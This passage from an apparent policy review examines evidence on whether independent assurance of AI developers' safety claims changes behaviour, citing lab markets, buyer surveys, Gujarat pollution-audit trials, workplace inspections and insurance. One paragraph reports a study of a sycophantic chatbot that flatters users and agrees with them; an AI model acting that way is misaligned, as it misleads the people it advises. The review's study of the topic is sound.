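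Evidence from laboratory markets also suggests that developers may not want precise assurance. In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, Shapiro and Vu (2025) studied markets with two sellers who could buy a certificate of quality. Sellers earned more when certificates were sometimes wrong than when they were always right. Suppose both products have a quality of 90. Accurate certificates show buyers that the two are equal, and the sellers undercut each other until neither makes a profit. A faulty certificate might rate one product at 95, which lets its seller charge more. The gain was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and sizeable when it ranged only from 80 to 100. Developers with similar safety records could therefore profit from an imprecise assessor. Since the experiment assigned quality to sellers, it can't show whether imprecise certificates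 would also lead them to spend less on quality.

### Do managers act differently when they expect an assessor?

An experimenter could test whether the prospect of assurance changes managers' investments by telling some managers that an assessor will examine their sustainability report, then comparing their choices with those of other managers. No one appears to have run such an experiment. Accounting researchers have tended instead to show investors assured reports and ask for their reactions.

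In the experimental markets of *Managers' green investment disclosures and investors' reaction* (Martin and Moser, 2016), participants acting as managers could make green investments that did nothing for future cash flows. Investors responded well when managers disclosed an investment and stressed its benefits to society instead of its cost to the company. Managers anticipated this and often stressed those benefits. But the investment always cost more than the favourable reaction was worth, and Martin and Moser conclude that managers invested because they cared about the social benefits.

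So managers do anticipate how readers will respond, which gives some support to the idea that they would also anticipate an assessor's response. But they also changed the emphasis of their disclosures, and an assessor who checks only whether each statement is true would not object to that. The managers were also willing to lose money on a good cause, which supports Askell and colleagues' doubts about the profit-only assumption. Assurance might still help outsiders recognise a manager who invests out of conviction.

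### Language models in the developer's role

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human players in the game from *Trust AI Regulation?* with language models. One model acted as a user, one as a developer and one as a regulator, and they played both a single-round and a ten-round version. All three players were copies of either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large. A developer earned 4 if the user adopted its system, minus 0.5 if it developed safely, or minus 1.5 if a strict regulator fined it for developing unsafely. If adopted, a safe developer therefore earned 3.5, while an unsafe one earned 2.5 under a strict regulator and 4 under a lenient one.

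In the single-round games where users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation, the GPT-4o players moved towards trust, strict regulation and safe development, while the Mistral Large players showed little trust under the same payoffs. Across all the games, Buscemi and colleagues found that both models played more pessimistically than the mathematical version of the game predicts, though GPT-4o played more optimistically than Mistral Large.

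A result that changes with the choice of language model is poor evidence about companies. The models had no money at stake, only numbers in a prompt. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have combined the payoffs with what it had learned from recent real-world data about users, regulators and AI companies. If so, the simulation partly repeats existing opinion about how these groups behave. The simulation also includes no safety disclosures, and its strict regulator always catches unsafe developers. Such simulations are cheap, so researchers can use them to find confusing instructions or badly chosen payoffs before paying human participants. They may also help researchers understand AI agents that companies or governments use to help draft rules, another use Buscemi and colleagues had in mind.

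### From a few pounds to billions

The size of an effect among students or Prolific users does not predict the size of the effect on a company. The prize for winning the AI race was £2, and the smallest donation that earned a certified label was worth about 60 cents. A frontier developer may give up many millions of dollars by delaying a launch, and it may lose far more if a scandal drives customers away. Raising the stakes increases both what a developer gives up by being honest and what it loses if caught, so the ratio between the two matters more than the amounts. Experimenters choose that ratio, and their results do not show what it is for OpenAI or Google.

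The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to AI companies than its size. Etilé and Teyssier changed one rule at a time, so they could show that unchecked claims raised sellers' profits without raising their donations. Anyone who expects self-reports to work better in AI needs to explain why companies would behave differently. Plausible reasons include employees who might tell the press that a claim is false, and large customers with their own experts. The students in the experiment set their donations alone at a screen, with no colleagues to object and no reputation to protect after the session ended.

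Other differences lead the experiments to overstate the effect of assurance. Generosity cost participants only a few cents, so they may have given more freely than executives who answer to shareholders would. Sellers also had no say in how they were checked, while a company can choose its assessor, negotiate which systems the assessor sees, and rewrite its safety framework to leave less to check. Sellers who made unchecked claims knew that they had a one in three chance of getting caught, whereas a company has to estimate its chance.

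## Experiments and surveys on buyers

Buyers in Etilé and Teyssier's laboratory market paid more for labelled goods even when the labels were uninformative. An assured disclosure brings an AI developer more revenue than a self-report only if customers can tell the two apart and care about the difference. Most research on AI buyers measures only stated preferences, but two experiments from 2026 measured revealed preferences, with small sums at stake.

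### Choosing between good and bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* describes a simulated market with 330 participants recruited on Prolific. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems of varying quality. A correct answer earned about 10 cents and a wrong one nothing. After every decision, participants learned the result and got ten new systems, so they couldn't find a good one and keep using it.

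Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15% of the time. Earlier research suggested that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and nobody told participants how many.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Under partial disclosure, others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. These lemons did well in tests but failed in use because they were trained on poor data. Under full disclosure, a benchmark group choosing among systems that included nine lemons saw both accuracy and data quality, and could identify the good system every time. The third column below follows from the design, and the last column converts participants' extra earnings into correct answers.

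| Lemons out of ten | What participants saw | Chance that a sensible pick is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions, compared with names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Names only | 68% | – |
| 3 | Accuracy | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | Names only | 45% | – |
| 6 | Accuracy | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | Names only | 23% | – |
| 9 | Accuracy | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 90% | 3.0 |

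The accuracy scores helped people avoid lemons but didn't make them use AI more often. With or without scores, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were lemons, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. With nine lemons, they would have had better odds answering unaided than delegating, even if they chose a system by its accuracy score.

Under full disclosure, participants delegated only 57.7% of decisions, although they could see that the system was right 90% of the time. As a result, each of them gave about five fewer correct answers over the 30 decisions. The researchers suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI.

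Better information moved business from bad suppliers to good ones, and honest safety work could win business for AI developers in the same way. But people still chose their own judgement over even the best supplier in more than 40% of decisions.

All the labels were accurate by design and no seller decided what to disclose, so participants had no reason to ask who had checked the scores. The experiment therefore tests whether information changes choices, and can't show whether people trust an assured disclosure more than a self-report. To test that, researchers could let sellers exaggerate their scores and tell buyers which scores a third party had verified. They would also need to charge more for the better systems, since in this experiment a good system cost no more than a bad one.

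### Bidding for a guarantee

Participants in the other experiment could spend their earnings on protection. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 people a choice between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a basket worth 35 coins that an AI had personalised using their data. Fifty coins were worth $1. Using the AI could lead to a data leak, after which a pricing algorithm would charge the participant 30 coins more for a later purchase. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a lottery instead of a data leak.

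When people knew the exact chance, about half used the AI, whether they faced a data leak or a lottery. When they knew only the range, 56% of the lottery group used it, compared with 42% of those whose preference data might leak and 34% of those whose age, gender and income might leak. A vague risk to their data put people off more than a precise one, so a developer might gain customers if an assessor could put a credible number on that risk.

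Participants then bid from 0 to 30 coins for a privacy label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. A computer drew a random price from the same range. Anyone who bid at least that price bought the label at the price drawn, and everyone else paid nothing and went without. Because a person's bid didn't affect the price, the best strategy was to bid exactly what the label was worth to them. Someone who valued it at 15 coins might have to pay 20 if they bid 25, or miss the chance to buy it for 10 if they bid 5.

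The personalised basket was worth 15 coins more than the standard one, so nobody should have paid more than 15 to use it safely. People who would avoid the AI without the label should have bid the full 15, while those who would use it anyway should have bid less, because they gained only by avoiding the expected harm from a leak. That harm is 9 coins, from a 30% chance of losing 30, plus any distress the leak would cause.

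People who had avoided the AI bid 13.6 on average, close to the theoretical value. Those who had used it bid 17.7, or about 35 cents, which is more than the label could have been worth to anyone. Erlei and colleagues take this as a sign of strong demand for verified privacy.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. People in the lottery group bid about as much to avoid the lottery as the others bid to avoid a leak, so many participants may have been paying for certainty about money rather than for privacy. The theoretical value of 15 was also the midpoint of the permitted range, so confused participants who bid near the middle would have come close to it by accident.

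A guarantee is also worth more than an assessor's opinion. The label cut the chance of a leak to zero, and participants knew it. If a user lowered their estimate of that chance from 30% to 15% after reading an assessor's report, they would expect to save 4.5 coins, half of what the guarantee saves. A user who suspected the assessor of leniency would value the report even less. Erlei and colleagues therefore describe their result as an upper bound on what verified disclosure can achieve.

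Participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, but they were more likely than others to use the AI in the second round. Only people who had used the AI before could suffer a leak, so those affected may have been keener on using it anyway. The second round also had a new platform, so it couldn't show whether customers would leave the company responsible for a leak.

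### What people say about certification labels

Surveys that ask about certification more directly have produced mixed results. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) report three studies of a label for "trustworthy AI". Participants in the first two imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to screen applications. Only some saw the label, and all rated their intention to use such systems from 1 to 7.

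| Study | Participants | Increase in intention to use the labelled system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and direct messages | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 232, recruited the same way | 2.2 points for a simple label, 2.5 for one listing seven principles |
| 3 | 846, chosen to resemble the UK population | 0.6 points |

The effect was smallest in the study with the most representative sample. That study also used a wider range of systems, and the label worked about as well for music and television recommendations as for decisions about jobs and university places. Buyers who weighed the evidence behind a label would presumably care more about the label when a job was at stake. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may treat the label as a quick sign of credibility. If so, a developer could gain nearly as much from a lenient certificate as from a demanding one.

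In the third study, each person rated two systems. One group saw a label on one of the two, and the other group saw no labels. People who saw a label rated the unlabelled system lower than the group without labels did, at 3.0 compared with 3.3 for intention to use and 3.9 compared with 4.2 for trust in its competence. Certification could therefore hurt uncertified competitors and give them a reason to seek a certificate, much as the unravelling argument predicts. But the descriptions explicitly said that the unlabelled system had not received a certificate. Developers don't usually advertise that they lack one, so real buyers would have to notice this themselves.

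Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest some of it. Some were told that a reliable agency had certified their AI adviser, others that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences, and others were given an AI adviser with no such information. The certificate and the proof had little effect on trust or on the amount people let the adviser invest. News that the investment had succeeded or failed changed their trust far more.

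The money was imaginary, so this result also reflects stated preferences. To explain an earlier null result, Tausch and colleagues cite the suggestion that labels help only when people start with little trust in a system. That would fit the job-screening studies, since people tend to distrust AI in hiring, but it fits less well with the label's success on music recommendations, where people presumably have less to worry about.

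Bad news about a product may also have less effect than safety campaigners hope. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports on 2,610 people who discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Labels disclosing the sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their stated likelihood of returning to it, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The labels had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

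### Whose approval counts?

An assurance report may be worth more or less to buyers depending on who signs it. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (2024), asked 404 people in the UK how far they would approve of one type of certifier for AI decisions in housing, pensions, policing, health and finance. Everyone read that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards. Average approval, on a scale from 1 to 7, was:

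| Certifier | Approval |
|---|---|
| Government institution | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself, declaring that it meets an industry standard | 4.17 |

The government scored significantly higher than the commercial third party and the company itself, but the other differences could be due to chance. The bottom two rows are discouraging for a developer thinking of hiring a commercial assessor, because participants approved of an outside firm no more than of a company vouching for itself. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that some people may not have understood the difference, or may have pictured a company with an ethics board that kept it honest. They chose the UK partly because trust in government is low there, so unusually trusting participants probably don't explain the preference for government.

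Focus groups give some idea of the reasons for these ratings. For *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study for the UK government, the research firm Thinks Insight & Strategy spoke to 35 people in two sessions each. When deciding whether to trust a product, participants relied on familiar brands, recommendations from friends, and whether a website looked well made, and did not look for assurance. They liked the idea of certification as a shortcut, and compared it with the lion stamp on British eggs, but showed little interest in how the certifier reached its decision.

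The 35 participants cared who the certifier was. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise, and doubted that developers could judge their own products while profiting from them. The phrase "trusted third party" didn't reassure them, because it could mean an independent body or just another business. Certification mattered less when the risk seemed very low or very high. Participants already trusted face recognition on their phones without it, and many would not ride in a self-driving car even if it were certified. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the responses suggest that ordinary customers might see only a badge, if anything, from a detailed public report.

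### Stated prices and actual subscriptions

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou, who works at the company Profound, estimated from these choices that users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review of their conversations.

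The $11.20 figure looks high given how few respondents had paid plans. Only 32% of the ChatGPT users and 18% of the Gemini users had one, including plans that an employer or school paid for. Participants could reject both hypothetical plans, but Zou left those answers out of the calculation. The figure therefore shows how people weigh privacy against price once they have chosen a plan, but doesn't show that they would start paying for one.

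The more trusted assistant is not always the more widely used one either. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for only 7%. Many users may never have tried Claude, and price, features and habit also matter.

Greater trust may bring in customers without raising the price they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI help with everyday life and work, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something each month. Among those willing to pay, trust did not clearly predict the amount. Median amounts ranged from $2 a month for emotional support to $8.99 for help at work. If the pattern is causal, assurance would earn a developer money mainly by adding subscribers.

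Surveys of this kind partly reflect behaviour. *LifeVal* (2026) compared what people said they would pay for AI help with outside measures such as household spending and the wages of people who do the same work. The two were moderately related, and the outside measures accounted for about 40% of the variation in the survey rankings. This relationship is strong enough to help rank the kinds of help people value, but too weak to predict what a safety certificate would earn.

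### Business customers

Many people who use AI at work don't choose the supplier. According to Zou, 28% of paying users of Microsoft's Copilot had bought a personal plan, and the rest had a plan through work or school. A purchasing department has more reason than a private customer to read an assurance report, because it buys for thousands of people, may employ security experts, and may have to answer to its customers if the AI fails.

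Practitioners seem interested in clearer information, at least when someone shows it to them. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people, mostly software developers, engineers and managers, about AI labels modelled on the energy ratings of household appliances. Many thought the labels would help less expert colleagues choose an AI model. Their trust depended on the label's usability and its issuer's credibility, but they disagreed about whether the issuer had to be a third party or could be the developer.

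These interviews are only indirect evidence about procurement. The labels covered accuracy, speed and energy use, not dangerous capabilities or whether a company follows its safety framework, and none of the interviewees was making a purchase. Data on contracts would be more informative, including how often customers demand an assurance report, how many suppliers they reject for lacking one, and whether they leave after a bad finding. A strict contract requirement could also influence developers without persuading every employee who uses the product. If a large customer refuses to buy without a report, a developer that lacks one loses the sale even if other buyers have never heard of assurance.

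### Would buyers cover the cost?

The audit itself is cheap for a developer with a mass market. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs about $1 million or more. For a hypothetical developer with 10 million subscribers, $1 million is 10 cents per subscriber per year, so raising the subscription price by one cent a month would cover it.

Safety work could cost far more. If a developer had to spend another $500 million a year on testing, safeguards and delayed launches to earn a good report, it would need about $4.20 more a month from each subscriber. If only one subscriber in ten would pay extra for assured safety, each of those subscribers would have to pay about $42 more a month, well above the $11.20 at which Zou's respondents valued keeping their conversations private. The developer could instead recover the cost by attracting customers from less careful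 companies, but this would work less well once competitors had equally good reports.

These studies also don't measure what buyers would pay to protect strangers, since participants were protecting their own earnings, data, job applications or investments. If a safeguard prevents an expected $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people, a customer who thinks only of their own share would pay at most 12.5 cents for it. Ten million such customers would together pay at most $1.25 million.

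The laboratory buyers who paid extra for charitable labels showed that real customers are not that selfish. But even a generous customer may reason that switching chatbots will barely change the chance of a catastrophe. A law, by contrast, would bind every developer, and people can endorse one in a poll with almost no effort or expense. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 US adults in which 89% supported mandatory independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release. The same share wanted companies to be required to publish their safety test results. Someone can sincerely hold both views and still subscribe to whichever assistant is cheapest or most useful.

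## Field trials of auditing in other industries

If few customers will pay for assured safety, developers may change only when a regulator acts on the assessor's report. The best evidence on whether that works comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when factories' pollution auditors gain more from an honest report than from a flattering one.

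### Gujarat's pollution audits

A 1996 court order required Gujarat's more polluting factories to be audited every year. An auditor visited three times, measured the pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Ordinarily, the factory chose and paid the auditor. The board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row.

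These safeguards did little to make audit reports reliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

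The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A common pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
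| Back-checks | None | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In year two, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings match the back-checks |

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors. These auditors had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the tiny solid and liquid particles in smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors had also put 73% of plants just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

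The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% in the reformed system. Some auditors in the reformed system still skewed their results slightly, and an unusual number of particulate readings continued to fall just within the limit.

In the ordinary system, 44% of readings broke the limit but auditors reported only 16% as violations, which suggests they caught a little over a third of them. In the reformed system the figures were 39% and 33%, a detection rate of roughly 85%. Both rates would be lower if auditors sometimes reported a clean reading as a violation. In the simple model of honest spending, raising the detection rate from 35% to 85% reduces the amount a liar must stand to lose for honesty to be the cheaper choice, from nearly three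 times the cost of the work to about 1.2 times.

Over the whole trial, the same audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both the old and the reformed rules at once.

### Did the factories get cleaner?

About six months after the last audit visits, independent agencies measured pollution in both groups. Because pollutants are measured in different units, Duflo and colleagues expressed the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much readings vary. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

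| Pollutants | Change under the reformed system | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Water | −0.30 | −0.61 to 0.01 |
| Air | −0.05 | −0.16 to 0.06 |

Pollution fell, but by an uncertain amount. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to, puts the fall at 28%. That is easier to picture than 0.21 standard deviations, but a single percentage doesn't show how close to zero the true effect might be.

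The dirtiest plants account for nearly all of the change. Up to the 75th percentile of pollution, readings in the two groups were almost the same, while at the 95th percentile they were more than half a standard deviation lower in the reformed group. The average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline statistically significant. They defend the extreme readings as genuine because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

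The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a fuller report on the trial, helps explain how pollution could fall with little change in compliance. One measure of organic waste in water averaged about 300 milligrams per litre at plants in the ordinary system and about 150 at plants in the reformed one. The limit for plants that discharge without further treatment is 30, so such a plant could halve its pollution and still exceed the limit.

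Accurate reports gave the worst polluters the most reason to act, because those plants faced the greatest risk of penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over, it did so in more than 70% of cases.

The water got cleaner, but factories may not have spent much more on pollution control. The researchers found no significant difference in investment or running costs, though their cost data were too noisy to rule one out. The fuller report includes anecdotes of plants that had installed treatment equipment under pressure from the board but left it switched off to save money. If that was common, better audits may mainly have made owners use equipment they already had. A developer might likewise respond to an audit by running a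 review it had been skipping, which would reduce risk while hardly changing its safety budget.

### Four reforms and a regulator

The trial can't show which reform was responsible, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution in that group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began at the start of the second year, while pollution reported under the ordinary system did not. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time.

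Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with back-checks. This argument is plausible and fits the models of auditor incentives. If it is right, copying only one reform into AI auditing might achieve much less than the trial did.

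The regulator oversaw both groups, so the trial also can't show what effect accurate reports would have without a regulator. In the year before the trial began, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Nobody tested whether plants would have cleaned up if the reports had gone only to their customers or their own directors.

Every plant was supposed to have an audit, so the trial compares good assurance with bad assurance, whereas the ideal experiment would compare assured disclosures with self-reports. The ordinary audits were so lenient, though, that they may have been little better than self-reports. About a third of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants in the ordinary system avoided filing.

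### More inspections, little change

The same team ran another trial alongside the audits. It hired recently retired pollution board staff to do extra inspections at 481 randomly chosen plants, while 480 others had the usual number. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 per plant each year.

The extra visits produced more warnings but hardly any more punishment. In the team's preliminary analysis in the fuller report, the average number of official citations per plant rose from 0.15 to 0.35 and closure warnings rose from 0.09 to 0.17, while utility disconnections stayed at 0.04. The estimated change in pollution was −0.10 standard deviations, with a range from −0.26 to 0.06, so the visits may have had no effect on it. The final paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), reports only a slight rise in compliance.

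Duflo and colleagues (2018) blame poor targeting of the extra inspections. The board already sent its inspectors mostly to plants it expected to be dirty, visiting some as many as ten times a year, while half of all plants had less than one visit a year. The random extra visits mostly went to plants that polluted too little to attract a severe penalty. Using simulations, the researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the board has poor information about the plants.

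The estimated effect of the audits is twice that of the inspections, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The estimates therefore don't show that honest audits work and extra inspections don't. The more useful finding is that little changed when inspectors found more violations but costly penalties didn't follow.

### Safety inspections at work

Random inspections have had clearer effects on workplace injuries. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency used a lottery to select some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. In testimony to a US House committee, Levine (2012) reported that inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the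 cost of injuries by 26%. The decline lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no sign of harm to jobs, sales or company survival.

The study isn't quite a randomised trial. The US Department of Labor notes in its review that the researchers didn't have the list from which the inspecting agency had drawn its lottery, so they had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region. The department therefore rates the evidence as moderate, although injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections.

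The same researchers later studied 13,251 workplaces in a federal programme that used a real lottery to assign inspections. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports a smaller effect. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, serious injuries fell by 3% at workplaces the lottery picked and by 4% at those inspectors actually visited. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). An inspection cost the government about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries, or around $4,250 per injury prevented.

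Other estimates from the federal programme are higher. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. The 4% figure may be lower partly because it is not adjusted for later inspections in the comparison group. Within three years, inspectors had visited 24% of the workplaces that the lottery passed over. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used a cutoff at which the chance of an inspection jumped, and estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 injury cases per 100 full-time workers.

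Based on these studies, inspections probably prevent injuries, though the size of the effect is unsettled. The studies are less direct evidence about assurance, because the inspectors worked for the government and checked conditions on the shop floor, not the accuracy of a published statement. As Levine points out, the California study also can't measure how the threat of inspection affects workplaces that inspectors don't visit, so it provides little evidence about whether firms prepare for a check in advance.

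### Why did some checks work better?

The effects are in different units, so they can't be meaningfully ranked from best to worst. But the settings differ in ways that probably matter.

One possible reason Gujarat's reformed audits had more effect than its extra inspections is that the regulator learned more from them. The reformed audits replaced reports that hid most violations. The extra inspections mostly added visits to plants that the regulator had little reason to punish. An AI audit that only confirms what a regulator could read in a system card should likewise have little effect.

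These industries also differ in who benefits from improvement. Injuries cost employers money through insurance claims and lost working time. Levine's figures imply that an average firm in the California study saved about $6,600 a year in claims alone. River pollution harms people downstream, and a factory owner gains little from stopping it unless someone imposes a penalty. Catastrophic AI risk is more like pollution because it falls mostly on outsiders.

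The workplace studies also show that inspections can distort the injury counts researchers use to judge them. Inspectors often find that a firm hasn't recorded some injuries, and order it to keep better records. Recorded injuries then rise even if the workplace has become safer. After the US government fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. For the California study, researchers used insurance claims instead, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's reasons for recording those. Anyone who compares the safety incidents that AI companies disclose before and after an audit law will face the same problem, and will need a count that the companies don't keep themselves.

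### Can someone else repeat the measurement?

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* calls it reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the Gujarat reforms would produce similar results in other audit markets, but the researchers warn in their own paper that the findings may not apply to other sectors.

The back-check is the hardest part to reproduce for AI. In Gujarat, a technician with no connection to the factory could visit about ten days after the auditor, take a sample from the same pipe and measure the same pollutants, without having to trust the owner or understand the business. Some claims in an AI safety disclosure can be rechecked in a similar way, but many can't.

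| Claim by the developer | How a second assessor could check it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored below a danger threshold | Run the test again | The company may supply a different version, or the test may depend on undisclosed settings |
| Safeguards block a certain kind of request | Try such requests | The company may have changed the safeguards since the audit |
| The safety team approved the launch beforehand | Read dated records and interview staff separately | The company wrote the records and employs the staff |
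| The remaining risk was acceptable | Review the reasoning | Two honest experts may disagree |

The last two claims matter most to a reader who wants to know whether a company follows its safety framework. A second assessor checking them would mostly see the same documents as the first, so a company that deceived one could deceive both. A disagreement between the two assessors wouldn't prove that either was dishonest, which makes it hard to base an assessor's pay on accuracy. Outcomes can't easily replace the second assessment either. Injuries are common enough for researchers to compare two groups of firms, but a year without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer was careful.

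Back-checks are less informative when there are few audits. Pollution varies from day to day, so even an honest auditor's reading won't match the back-check exactly, and judging accuracy takes many comparisons. Gujarat's bonus formula averaged readings for nine pollutants, and if each audited plant had all three of its visits, the colleges would have repeated about 100 visits a year. If six AI developers each had one audit a year, back-checking 20% of them would mean about one back-check a year. A regulator could get more comparisons by rechecking individual claims. If each audit verified 100 claims, a second assessor could recheck 20 from every company.

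In the fuller report, Duflo and colleagues list the steps through which better audits were supposed to reduce pollution. Adapted to AI, and with two conditions added that Gujarat met from the start, they suggest what would have to hold for a similar effect:

1. Assessors gain more from accuracy than from pleasing the developer. Illinois will let developers pay their auditors, as factories did in Gujarat's ordinary system.
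2. Assessors have the skill and access to find the truth. Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution and only needed a reason to do it. For AI, audits thorough enough to catch most deliberate concealment are still only a proposal.
3. Somebody can check the assessors' work, at least for the claims that a second team can test again.
4. The developer can't loosen the standard. Factories had to meet limits set by law, while AI developers write their own safety frameworks.
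5. The developer expects a bad report to be expensive. Gujarat's board could shut a plant down, whereas the fines in the Illinois law are small for a large developer.
6. The developer knows how to reduce the risk at a price it is willing to pay. Many of the factories had treatment equipment on site. If nobody knows how to make a model safe enough, an accurate report can only persuade the company to delay or restrict it.

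Random assignment would be one of the easier reforms to copy. Since 2015, according to J-PAL, software run by Gujarat's board has picked the auditor for each factory in the scheme, so neither the auditor nor the officials have a say. A public agency could do the same for AI once there are enough qualified assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and a new auditor could get to know a dye factory in a day, but learning a frontier developer's systems takes far longer. For complex businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year at a time, which would save repeated work but give the auditor and the company more time to grow close.

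## Rewards for assured safety: insurance, liability protection and procurement

The fines in the Illinois AI law are unlikely to deter a large developer as much as Gujarat's regulator deterred the dirtiest factories. Some policymakers and investors would therefore rather offer developers rewards, such as cheaper insurance or protection from lawsuits. In the simple model of honest spending, a reward makes safety work profitable only if somebody checks the developer's claims about that work, so the evidence required for the reward matters as much as its size.

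| Reward | Who pays | What triggers it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower insurance premium | The insurer, out of claims it expects to avoid | An audit, a test or a questionnaire | Hide past incidents; show the insurer only its safest product |
| Protection from lawsuits | Injured people who can't recover their losses | A certificate that was valid when the harm occurred | Pick a lenient certifier |
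| Preference in public contracts | Taxpayers, if cheaper bidders drop out | A certificate or a signed declaration | Certify one product and neglect the rest |
| Subsidy | Taxpayers | Reported safety spending | Relabel ordinary engineering as safety work |

### Cheaper insurance

An insurer charges enough to cover the claims it expects, plus its costs and profit. Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance each year of facing a $50 million claim, so its expected claims are $1 million a year. If the insurer concludes from an audit that the chance is only 1%, it can cut the premium by about $500,000. That would pay for half of a moderate-assurance audit and none of the safety work. If the possible claim were $500 million, the same change in probability would save the company $5 million. Insurance is therefore a strong incentive only for companies that could lose a lot in court.

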